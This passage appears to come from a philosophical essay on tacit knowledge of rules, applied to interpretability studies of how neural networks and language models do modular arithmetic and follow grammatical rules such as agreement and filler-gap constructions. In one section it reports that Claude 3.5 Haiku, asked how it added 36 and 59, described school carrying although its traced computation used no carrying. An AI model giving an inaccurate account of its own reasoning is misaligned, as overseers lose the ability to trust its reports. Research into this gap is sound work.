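The first line stands for 113 axioms, one for each number, which work like the axioms for names in Evans's language. Each axiom is needed for the 225 pairs that contain its number, while the other two lines are needed for every pair. One circle would be enough to derive every answer, because no two numbers share a position on it. But a rule with one circle would not match the causes of the network's answers, since all five circles contribute to them.

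Even this match is imperfect. The formulas account for 93% to 98% of the variation in the signals that the output layer reads, so Davies could still say that the network knows the rule only approximately. But when Nanda and colleagues kept only the parts of the hidden units' activity that fit the formulas, the error fell by 77%, so the departures from the rule were making the network worse. That looks more like a rule carried out with some noise than like Smolensky's picture, in which the rule idealises a messier process that actually produces the answers.

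Most of these tests remove something, so they resemble Evans's evidence from loss. A test closer to Davies's requirement about revision would turn the combined angle on each circle one step further, just before the network scores the answers. If the description is right, all 12,769 answers should go up by one (with 112 becoming 0).

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 59. They call the method above the *Clock* algorithm, and they found that some networks use a different one, *Pizza*. A Pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but it takes the midpoint between their positions instead of adding their angles.

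On an ordinary clock, the midpoints between 1 and 5, 2 and 4, and 11 and 7 all lie on the line between 3 and 9, and each pair adds up to 6. Each sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the line that the midpoint is on. This fails when the numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different.

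The score that one circle gives to an answer c reflects this weakness:

Clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

Pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on the difference between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the algorithms apart. They compared two networks that got every answer right, one with normal attention and one with constant attention, which gives every token equal weight.

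| | Constant attention (Pizza) | Normal attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| How far the right answer's score is independent of the difference between the numbers (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| How similarly the score responds to small changes in each number's embedding (1 = identically) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The second row works as a test because the Clock algorithm multiplies coordinates of the two numbers together, so the effect of changing one depends on the other, whereas averaging treats both numbers alike. When Zhong and colleagues kept just one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the numbers, as the formula predicts, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

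The first test needs only the scores that a network gives to its answers, so anyone who can see those scores can run it without looking inside the network. The scores are rather like the further dispositions that Quine thought might favour one grammar over another. The other two tests require access to the network's embeddings.

The Clock network is the clearer case of a causal common factor, because each circle contributes in the same way to every sum. In a Pizza network, a circle's contribution can fall below 3% of its maximum when the numbers are nearly opposite, and the other circles have to compensate. The contribution never falls to zero, because 59 is odd and so no two numbers are exactly opposite. But the mixture of causes varies from pair to pair, much as Davies expected of distributed networks. The two networks may still know the same rule. Both use the positions of the numbers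 and of their sum, so we could say they are alike at Peacocke's level 1.5 and differ only in their algorithm, at Marr's level 2.

These two algorithms are not the only possible ones. Among networks that reached perfect accuracy, only about a third of those with one layer had circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along lines or complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of their algorithms for later work.

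### Heuristics or a helix

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four of them, including Llama3-8B and GPT-J, solve short problems such as "226 − 68 =". They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table.

Researchers swapped activations between problems to find the parts of Llama3-8B that matter for arithmetic. About 200 units in each of the 16 middle and late MLPs were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic performance. Many of these units respond to simple patterns. One is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. No such unit can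 find the answer alone, but when the answer is 158, for example, many of them each raise its score slightly.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important units into types of this kind. When they disabled one type at a time, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that the heuristic should help with, and by less on other problems. They could also predict from a problem alone which units it depended on, and disabling those units lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of other heuristic units.

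Copies of Pythia-6.9B saved throughout its training show that these heuristics built up gradually and were already the main source of correct answers at the earliest stage tested. There was no sign of the late switch from one method to another that occurs in the small networks.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models and Llama3.1-8B, a close relative of a third, and reached a different conclusion. They gave the models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that the models' vectors for numbers lie roughly on a *helix*, which circles while moving in one direction, like a coiled spring. The vector for a number a is approximately a fixed combination of nine values: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle for T = 10 repeats every ten numbers and so gives the last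 digit, while the circle for T = 2 shows whether the number is odd or even.

To test whether GPT-J uses this code, they ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's vector with the helix's approximation of the right number's vector. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the actual vector and 6.13 for a standard nine-dimensional summary of it. A similar helix for a + b appears at the end of the prompt. They propose that MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build this helix using a version of the Clock algorithm, and that later layers read the answer from it.

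The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A unit that responds to even numbers is using the circle for T = 2, and a unit that responds to sums between 150 and 180 could be using the line and the largest circle. Nikankin and colleagues regard such features as part of the explanation, alongside many other heuristics. The accounts still differ on how the models get from a and b to a + b, the step that matters most for the criterion. Either one mechanism performs this step for all pairs, or hundreds of units each perform it for a few. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate this step, and that the Clock algorithm might be only one of several methods the models use together.

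### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, works out 36 + 59. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes their method, which replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders, whose units are called features. The researchers found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, using features for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60", and arrives at "near 92". The other works out the last digit, using a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", and arrives at "ends in 5". Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

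When the researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. But they found no carrying when they traced the model's computation. By the definitions used here, the model has explicit but not tacit knowledge of the carrying rule, like Quine's schoolboys once they no longer rely on the grammar they can recite. This applies only when the model answers immediately. If it writes out its working, the carrying rule may well guide what it writes.

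The feature for 6 and 9 is a good candidate for a causal common factor. It covers 200 of the 10,000 sums of numbers below 100, counting both orders, and it also works outside arithmetic problems. In one case, the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1995. The feature for 6 and 9 was active, and when the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. Only the last digit changed, and it matched the last digit of 9 + 9 = 18. The mirror constraint predicts this result for a state that determines the last digit.

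The result does not establish that the model has a separate entry for each pair of last digits, as in a table that a child learns by heart. Bushnaq and colleagues found that transcoders tend to use whatever capacity they have, so they may divide one mechanism into many features. For example, a mechanism that adds digits on a circle with ten positions would also turn a 6 and a 9 into a 5, and a transcoder might represent it as a hundred separate entries.

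### Fourteen and February

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, came closer to isolating the step from a and b to a + b. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "what month is six months after August?" The model answers this question by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The small networks answer by going round a circle, and Llama could have done the same, because its vectors for months lie on a circle with twelve positions.

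Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where the addition happens. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could replace the month or the number of months separately and get the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Just after it, they could no longer cleanly replace the inputs separately, but they could replace the result. They found the same pattern in the other tasks, which suggests that this MLP does the addition in all of them.

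They then copied results between tasks. When they copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", and did so about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. In the other direction, copying the result from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum tended to produce 14 or 114. Across all the questions about months, copying in this direction gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Questions with the same month as their answer but different sums, such as 9 and 21 for September, produced different numbers.

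We would expect this of a model that follows the textbook rule of adding first and then removing any excess. The small network has no state that distinguishes 126 from 13, whereas Llama has one that distinguishes 14 from 2. Interventions can therefore show that two systems follow different statements of a modular rule, and they can also show which step went wrong. Llama usually failed to name the month twenty months after October. But in 63% of swaps from month questions it had got wrong, the output was the correct sum, such as 30, so the mistake came in converting the sum to a month.

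Feucht and colleagues also identified 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2% of the total, that take part in the addition in all four tasks. The units form clusters, each of which computes the sum on a circle with a particular period, such as 2, 5 or 10. This helps reconcile the two earlier accounts. A single unit looks like a heuristic because it responds to sums that leave a certain remainder when divided by the period, but the units in a cluster together work out the position of any sum on one circle.

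The evidence has gaps. Feucht and colleagues had to make the signals ten times stronger than usual to change the model's answers by adjusting the circles directly, and they note that these features alone may not fully override later processing. The heuristics account also has defenders. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) takes it as a starting point and looks for heuristic units that handle sums whether they are written in symbols, words or code.

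*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) offers evidence of sharing from a wider range of models. In 13 models, it identified the units that matter for problems written in numerals, then measured their effect on problems in other formats. The models tended to answer correctly where these units had the strongest effect. This suggests that models do best in an unfamiliar format when they can reuse their mechanism for numerals.

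### One rule, many rules or neither

Suppose a system adds numbers below 100 using only two mechanisms. One finds ten consecutive numbers that include the sum, and the other finds the sum's last digit. Exactly one of any ten consecutive numbers has a given last digit, so the system always gets the right answer. If the same two mechanisms produce the answers to all 10,000 sums, the system tacitly knows two rules that together are equivalent to addition over this range. It does not know the rule for carrying, but it would be odd to deny that it knows how to add.

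If the second mechanism is really a hundred separate ones, each for one pair of last digits, then the system tacitly knows a hundred narrow rules, for example that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. It merely conforms to the general rule for last digits. It resembles the readers that had separate mechanisms for BA and BE but a single one for final M. Some of its answers share a cause, but not as many as the general rule requires.

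Real heuristics may not even amount to narrow rules. Nikankin and colleagues counted a unit as implementing a heuristic if its activity overlapped with the expected pattern by more than 60%. So a unit for problems whose first number is even might be active for most of them but not when that number is 226. On Davies's strict criterion, it would not count as knowledge of any rule about even numbers, because it does not contribute to every case. These lapses also affect the model's answers. The problems Llama3-8B got wrong had more relevant heuristics than those it got right, but those heuristics gave the correct answer less support.

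Feucht and colleagues' clusters support the first possibility for addition in Llama-3.1-8B. The model seems to know, though only approximately, a handful of rules that work across different pairs and tasks, roughly one for each circle. There is less reason to think that it has one set of rules for all arithmetic, since Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important units for each operation were specific to that operation.

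In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat compact circuits as a mark of understanding, which they divide into three levels. A model has *conceptual understanding* when it represents a thing's various appearances in the same way, and *state-of-the-world understanding* when it connects such representations into facts. It has *principled understanding* when it replaces memorised facts with a circuit that generates them. Their main example of principled understanding is the network that adds modulo 113, which compressed its training examples into a circuit that also works for new ones.

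Philosophers have long held that the deepest understanding uses few principles, and a bag of heuristics falls short of that standard. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people need simple principles because their working memory is small. A language model can run a great many heuristics at once, so simplicity may not be necessary for every kind of understanding.

The Evans–Davies criterion supports part of this reply. It sets no limit on the number of rules, and Syst still knows fifteen rules even if someone could design a reader with fewer. But the number of causes matters, because a system with a separate cause for every case has only a list. Compactness alone also does not show which principle a network has learned. Beckmann and Queloz write of the principle that connects all the facts of modular addition, as though there were only one, but the small networks and Llama reach such answers by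 different rules.

They also point out that a model may contain a circuit for a principle and still give answers that violate it. Work they cite on syllogisms found a circuit that handles logical form correctly, but other mechanisms, which respond to whether the statements are plausible, often override it. The model is thus less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit. If the logical circuit still favours the right answer in both cases, the model may tacitly know the rule of inference but fail to conform to it. If the other mechanisms switch the circuit off whenever the statements are absurd, the model knows at best a narrower rule, which covers only arguments whose statements it treats as plausible.

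## Rules of grammar in language models

An English verb agrees in number with its subject, whatever comes between them. We write "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where "are" agrees with "keys" although the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular.

A language model that tacitly knows the agreement rule has one mechanism that helps cause its choice of verb in every construction the rule covers. Suppose an experimenter finds that mechanism in sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are" and changes it so that the model prefers "is". The same change should work in sentences with a relative clause ("The keys that the man lost are") and in sentences with nothing between subject and verb. It should have little effect on choices the rule doesn't cover, such as tense. A model with a separate mechanism for each construction could choose the same verbs, but an intervention that worked in one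 construction would fail in the others.

### Agreement between subject and verb

Early studies examined recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry information forward. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, found that two units stored most of the long-distance information about grammatical number. Other units, which tracked sentence structure, partly controlled these two. According to *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), the activity of one structure-tracking unit followed the link between subject and verb consistently across several constructions.

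For transformers, a detailed account comes from Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They studied Pythia-1b, a model with a billion parameters, and measured its preference for one verb form by a logarithm:

G = log(probability of "is" / probability of "are")

After phrases like "The key to the cabinet", G averages 3.48, which makes "is" about 32 times as probable as "are". Yao and colleagues found 18 units and one attention head that account for most of this preference. When they replaced the activations of these components with their averages over many sentences, G fell to 0.76, which makes "is" only about twice as probable as "are". When they instead used the activations from "The keys to the cabinet", G fell to −2.29, which makes "are" about ten times as probable as "is". A complete reversal would have given −3.48, so the swap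 produced 83% of the full change.

Ten of the units are active at the subject when it is plural. The attention head carries this information to the end of the phrase, where the other eight units affect the choice of verb form. Some of those eight make the correct form more likely, and others make it less likely. Nearly all of the head's effect comes from a single direction in its output.

Yao and colleagues found these parts using only sentences with prepositional phrases, and then tested them on others:

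| What comes between subject and verb | Preference lost with average activations | Reversal achieved by swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase ("to the cabinet") | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause, subject gap ("that opened the cabinet") | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause, object gap ("that the man lost") | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Various (sentences from Wikipedia) | 73% | 82% |

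This is close to what the criterion predicts for one rule, and activations from one construction could also control the verb in another. But the circuit failed in sentences with an added adverb, and activations from sentences with nothing before the verb worked poorly in other constructions, although the rule covers both cases. The circuit is also incomplete, since a second attention head and some units at the preposition carry information about number too. On Davies's strict criterion, these 18 units and one head do not amount to knowledge of the agreement rule, though they come much nearer to it than a set of separate habits would.

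The circuit changed during training. Pythia-1b got 99.0% of the sentence pairs right after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and 94.8% at the end. Two other heads contributed most of the effect early on, but by step 18,000 the later head contributed more than they did. The criterion allows such changes, because it requires different sentences to share a cause at a given time, and that cause can change later.

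A broader rule might cover other kinds of agreement, such as "these keys" and "the girls saw themselves". In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied seven models and located the units that respond most to each of 67 English grammatical phenomena. Different kinds of agreement used overlapping sets of units. Overlap is weaker evidence for such a rule than transfer is, because separate mechanisms can share units, as they did in the small networks that Braun and colleagues analyzed.

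### Fillers and gaps

In "I know who the man liked", the verb "liked" has no object. Linguists call the empty position after the verb a *gap* and "who", which belongs there, the *filler*. Many constructions have a filler and a gap, and many theories of grammar explain them by one shared mechanism. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested whether language models have such a mechanism. They paired seven constructions with similar sentences that have no gap, and counted how often each construction occurs in 16,622 sentences from the web.

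| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked. | I know that the man liked him | 308 (with the next row) |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked. | I wonder if the man liked him | |
| Direct question | Who did the man like? | Did the man like him | 82 |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked was | The boy and the man liked him | 504 |
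| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked. | It was clear that the man liked the boy | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked was | That the man liked it | 6 |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked. | Actually, the man liked the boy | 6 |

The model's next token shows whether it predicts a gap. After "I know who the man liked" it should predict a full stop, and after "I know that the man liked" it should predict a word like "him".

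Boguraev and colleagues used distributed alignment search on Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. For each layer and each word position from the filler onwards, they learned one direction, a, from 200 sentences and their counterparts. If b is the activation for the sentence without a gap and s is the activation for the sentence with one, the intervention replaces b with

b + ((s − b)·a)a

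This copies the value along a from s to b, to make the model continue the gapless sentence as though it had a gap. An intervention's score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which it changes the odds in favour of the new continuation, so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

In one experiment, they learned each direction from all the constructions but one and then tested it on the one left out. They also varied whether the filler was a person ("who") or a thing ("what"). Their statistical analysis of the 1.4-billion-parameter model implies these average scores:

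| Test sentences | Intervening at the filler | Intervening at the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Constructions used in training, same kind of filler | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| New construction, same kind of filler | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Constructions used in training, other kind of filler | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| New construction, other kind of filler | 0.5 | 6.8 |

Changing the construction made little difference at the verb, which suggests a shared mechanism. But the verb is the last word before the prediction, so a direction there might work in several constructions simply because it favours a full stop over "him". Boguraev and colleagues controlled for this with sentences in which the choice between "ran" and "liked" decides whether a full stop or "him" comes next. The interventions affected these sentences, and subject–verb agreement, significantly less than any group of sentences with gaps.

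The effect of "who" and "what" is harder to reconcile with a single rule. The usual rule for gaps does not depend on whether the filler is a person, yet at both positions in the table, changing the filler weakened the intervention more than changing the construction did. The model may have partly separate mechanisms for people and things, like the reader that handles BA and DE separately.

Transfer also depended on frequency. Directions learned from common constructions tended to work somewhat better on other constructions, and rare constructions tended to respond more to directions learned from others. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that rare constructions appear too seldom in training for a model to develop separate mechanisms for them, so it reuses those of similar, more common constructions. There were two exceptions. Relative clauses are the most common construction, but directions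 learned from them transferred to few others, and topicalisation is rare but responded little to directions learned from other constructions. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to how little these constructions resemble the rest. This is plausible, but with so few constructions it is easy to find an explanation after seeing the results.

The most serious failure was on longer sentences. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", the filler "who" belongs to a verb in a second clause. Directions learned from one-clause sentences worked on the first few words, which look the same in both kinds of sentence, but lost most of their effect around "said that the" and only partly recovered it by the final verb. A rule of grammar should apply however many clauses intervene, since Chomsky's reason for thinking that speakers have rules was that rules can apply repeatedly.

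### Disputes over the shared mechanism

Rozner and Shain (2026) object in *Perturbation* that some of this transfer may come from shared words. Relative clauses and pseudo-clefts can both continue with "was", for example, but the agreement sentences share almost no continuations with the sentences with gaps, so weak transfer to agreement proves little. They add that distributed alignment search can find effects even in untrained models.

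Their own test closely resembles Davies's requirement about revision. They train the model for a few steps on one example, so that it continues "I know who the man liked" with "him" instead of a full stop. Then they check for which other sentences the model's predictions change. To remove the influence of shared words, they subtract the change in similar sentences that have the same possible continuations but no gap.

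Untrained models showed no transfer. In Pythia-1.4B after 512 training steps, the change spread equally to sentences with and without gaps. A difference appeared by about step 2,000, and by the end of training the change spread much more to sentences with gaps. It also spread between one-clause and two-clause sentences, where Boguraev and colleagues had found only weak transfer. This is good evidence that the constructions share some of the weights that produce their continuations, but the method does not show which ones.

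Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, looked for the model components involved by swapping the activations of whole attention heads and MLPs. In Pythia-1B, the same three middle-layer heads carried information about the filler in all seven constructions. These results held for new words and sentence patterns, whereas directions found by distributed alignment search often failed on them.

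Kumon and Yanaka also strengthened the three heads and tested the model on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Its judgements about fillers and gaps generally improved, including for kinds of gap not used to find the heads. But so did its judgements about agreement when a phrase or clause separated the subject from the verb. The heads may therefore serve a more general function, such as linking distant words that depend on each other. In that case they are a common cause of behaviour under several rules, and changing them fails the requirement of having little effect on behaviour under other rules.

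The same study also gives an example of separate habits. English speakers accept "No student has ever left" but not "The student has ever left". Words like "ever" and "any" need a suitable context, such as a negative, a question or a phrase with "only". Kumon and Yanaka tested eight such contexts and found that different attention heads and MLPs mattered in different ones. They found no single mechanism.

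Linguists also care how much text a model needs before its constructions share a mechanism, because children learn these constructions early. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, studied a small model trained on 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child receives by the age of 12. A direction learned from direct questions scored 10.6 on other questions but 6.2 on topicalisation. A direction learned from topicalisation scored 9.8 on topicalisation and 7.8 on questions. Transfer was partial, and it was stronger from topicalisation, the rarer construction, to questions than the other way round, the opposite of what one would expect from their frequency. With further training, transfer became equally strong both ways.

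Some rules also seem to hold only by degrees. Linguists have proposed that a filler, such as "what", cannot belong to just one of two phrases joined by "and". This correctly excludes "I know what she hates art and loves", but it also excludes "I know what she looked down and saw", which most people accept. *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) compared people's ratings of 33 such phrases with how strongly 25 models predicted a gap, and found correlations from 0.54 to 0.80.

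Boguraev and Mahowald learned directions in three of the models from simple sentences such as "I saw what she got" and applied them to the joined phrases. The directions worked best where the model already expected a gap. Boguraev and Mahowald conclude that the models use their ordinary mechanism for gaps in these phrases too, but that something blocks it, and how strongly depends on the words. A rule without exceptions would not match these causes. People's judgements are also graded, so this does not make the models less like human speakers. Boguraev and colleagues had earlier asked how systematic a piece of grammatical behaviour must be to count as following a rule.

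### Grammatical features shared across languages

Many languages distinguish singular from plural or past from present, and a model could represent each distinction once for all languages or separately for each. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) investigated this in Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English text, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages.

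They trained *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. For each language and grammatical concept, they also trained a simple classifier on the middle layer's activations to detect, for instance, whether a sentence contains a plural. They then identified the 32 features that affected each classifier most. Up to half of these features were the same across languages, and one was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

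Removing every feature shared by at least two languages lowered the classifiers' average accuracy for Llama to 61%, which is close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. The classifiers therefore depend on shared features. But Brinkmann and colleagues built the classifiers, so this does not show that Llama depends on those features when it generates text.

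Brinkmann and colleagues therefore changed one feature at a time while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Turning up a feature for the past tense, for example, could switch the translation from present to past. The changes seldom affected other concepts, but for some concepts changing one feature was often not enough. They also had to adjust the strength of the change for each concept and language, often beyond the feature's normal range, and some interventions produced nonsense. Some features with a large effect on a classifier had no similar effect on what the model wrote.

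In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found a direction for subject number in English sentences and used it to switch Spanish verbs between singular and plural in Gemma 2B. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared the attention heads involved in subject-verb agreement across 29 languages and five families of models. The heads overlapped only partly, and more so among languages whose verbs change to agree with their subjects. English resembled those languages mainly in the third person singular, where its present-tense verbs take an "-s". *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that interventions learned for a construction in one language also worked in other languages and with different words.

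### A shared category is not yet a shared rule

A feature for "plural" is a causal common factor because it helps cause many different outputs. But it corresponds to a category used in rules rather than to a rule, much as the state for a in Evans's language corresponds to one name. The agreement rule picks out one noun in the sentence as the subject and makes the verb depend on that noun's number.

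Suppose a model has one plural feature for all sentences but a separate way of finding the subject in each construction. Turning the feature on just before the verb would produce "are" in every construction, and perhaps in every language. The intervention would transfer perfectly even though the model had no common mechanism for choosing "keys" over "cabinet" as the subject. It would show only that the model uses one mechanism to turn the plural feature into a verb form.

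Brinkmann and colleagues' results are evidence of shared categories, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà's flipped verbs are evidence of a shared last step. The circuit in Pythia-1b comes closer to a shared rule, because the same head carries number from the subject to the verb in several constructions. But Yao and colleagues chose the subject's position when they intervened on the first ten units, and their circuit does not include whatever directs the head to the subject. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet" and "The keys that the man lost", the subject is also the first noun, so a head that attended to the first noun would work equally well.

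To test whether one mechanism finds the subject in every construction, an experimenter could change whatever directs the attention head so that it draws on the nearest noun instead of the subject. If there is one such mechanism, verbs should start to agree with the nearest noun in every construction at once. The experiment would also need sentences such as "Near the cabinets, the key is", where the first noun is not the subject, to distinguish finding the subject from finding the first noun.

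### Two grammars for the same sentences

The experiments on gaps address one version of Quine's question. A grammar with one rule for all seven constructions can allow the same sentences as a grammar with seven separate rules, just as the 20-axiom theory and the list theory give the same meanings. Interventions can distinguish models organised in these two ways. The Pythia models seem to fall between the two, with a mechanism that the constructions partly share and that also depends on the kind of filler.

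For "ever" and "any", the evidence favours a grammar that lists the contexts where these words can appear over one that states a single condition for all of them. However, linguists disagree about whether a single condition covers all the contexts, so the model may have separate mechanisms because English has no single rule to learn.

In Quine's example, the two grammars divide the phrase ABC in different places, and none of the studies above compares grammars that differ in this way. An experimenter could look for a single state that represents "old keys" in "the old keys". Replacing it with the state for "new boxes" should have the matching effect whether the phrase begins with "the", "my" or "these". If the model had such a state but no comparable one for "the old", this would favour the division into "the" and "old keys".

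Finding the phrases in a model's activations would not show that the model uses them. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), small transformers learned agreement with up to three distracting phrases and chose the right verb more than 99% of the time. The researchers could read information about the sentence's hierarchical structure from the activations, but the networks did not need it to choose the verb. They needed one attention link from the subject to the verb, and blocking it cut accuracy to about 50% in three of the four networks. A transformer can process each word using information directly from any earlier word, so for some phrases it may use neither of Quine's two divisions.
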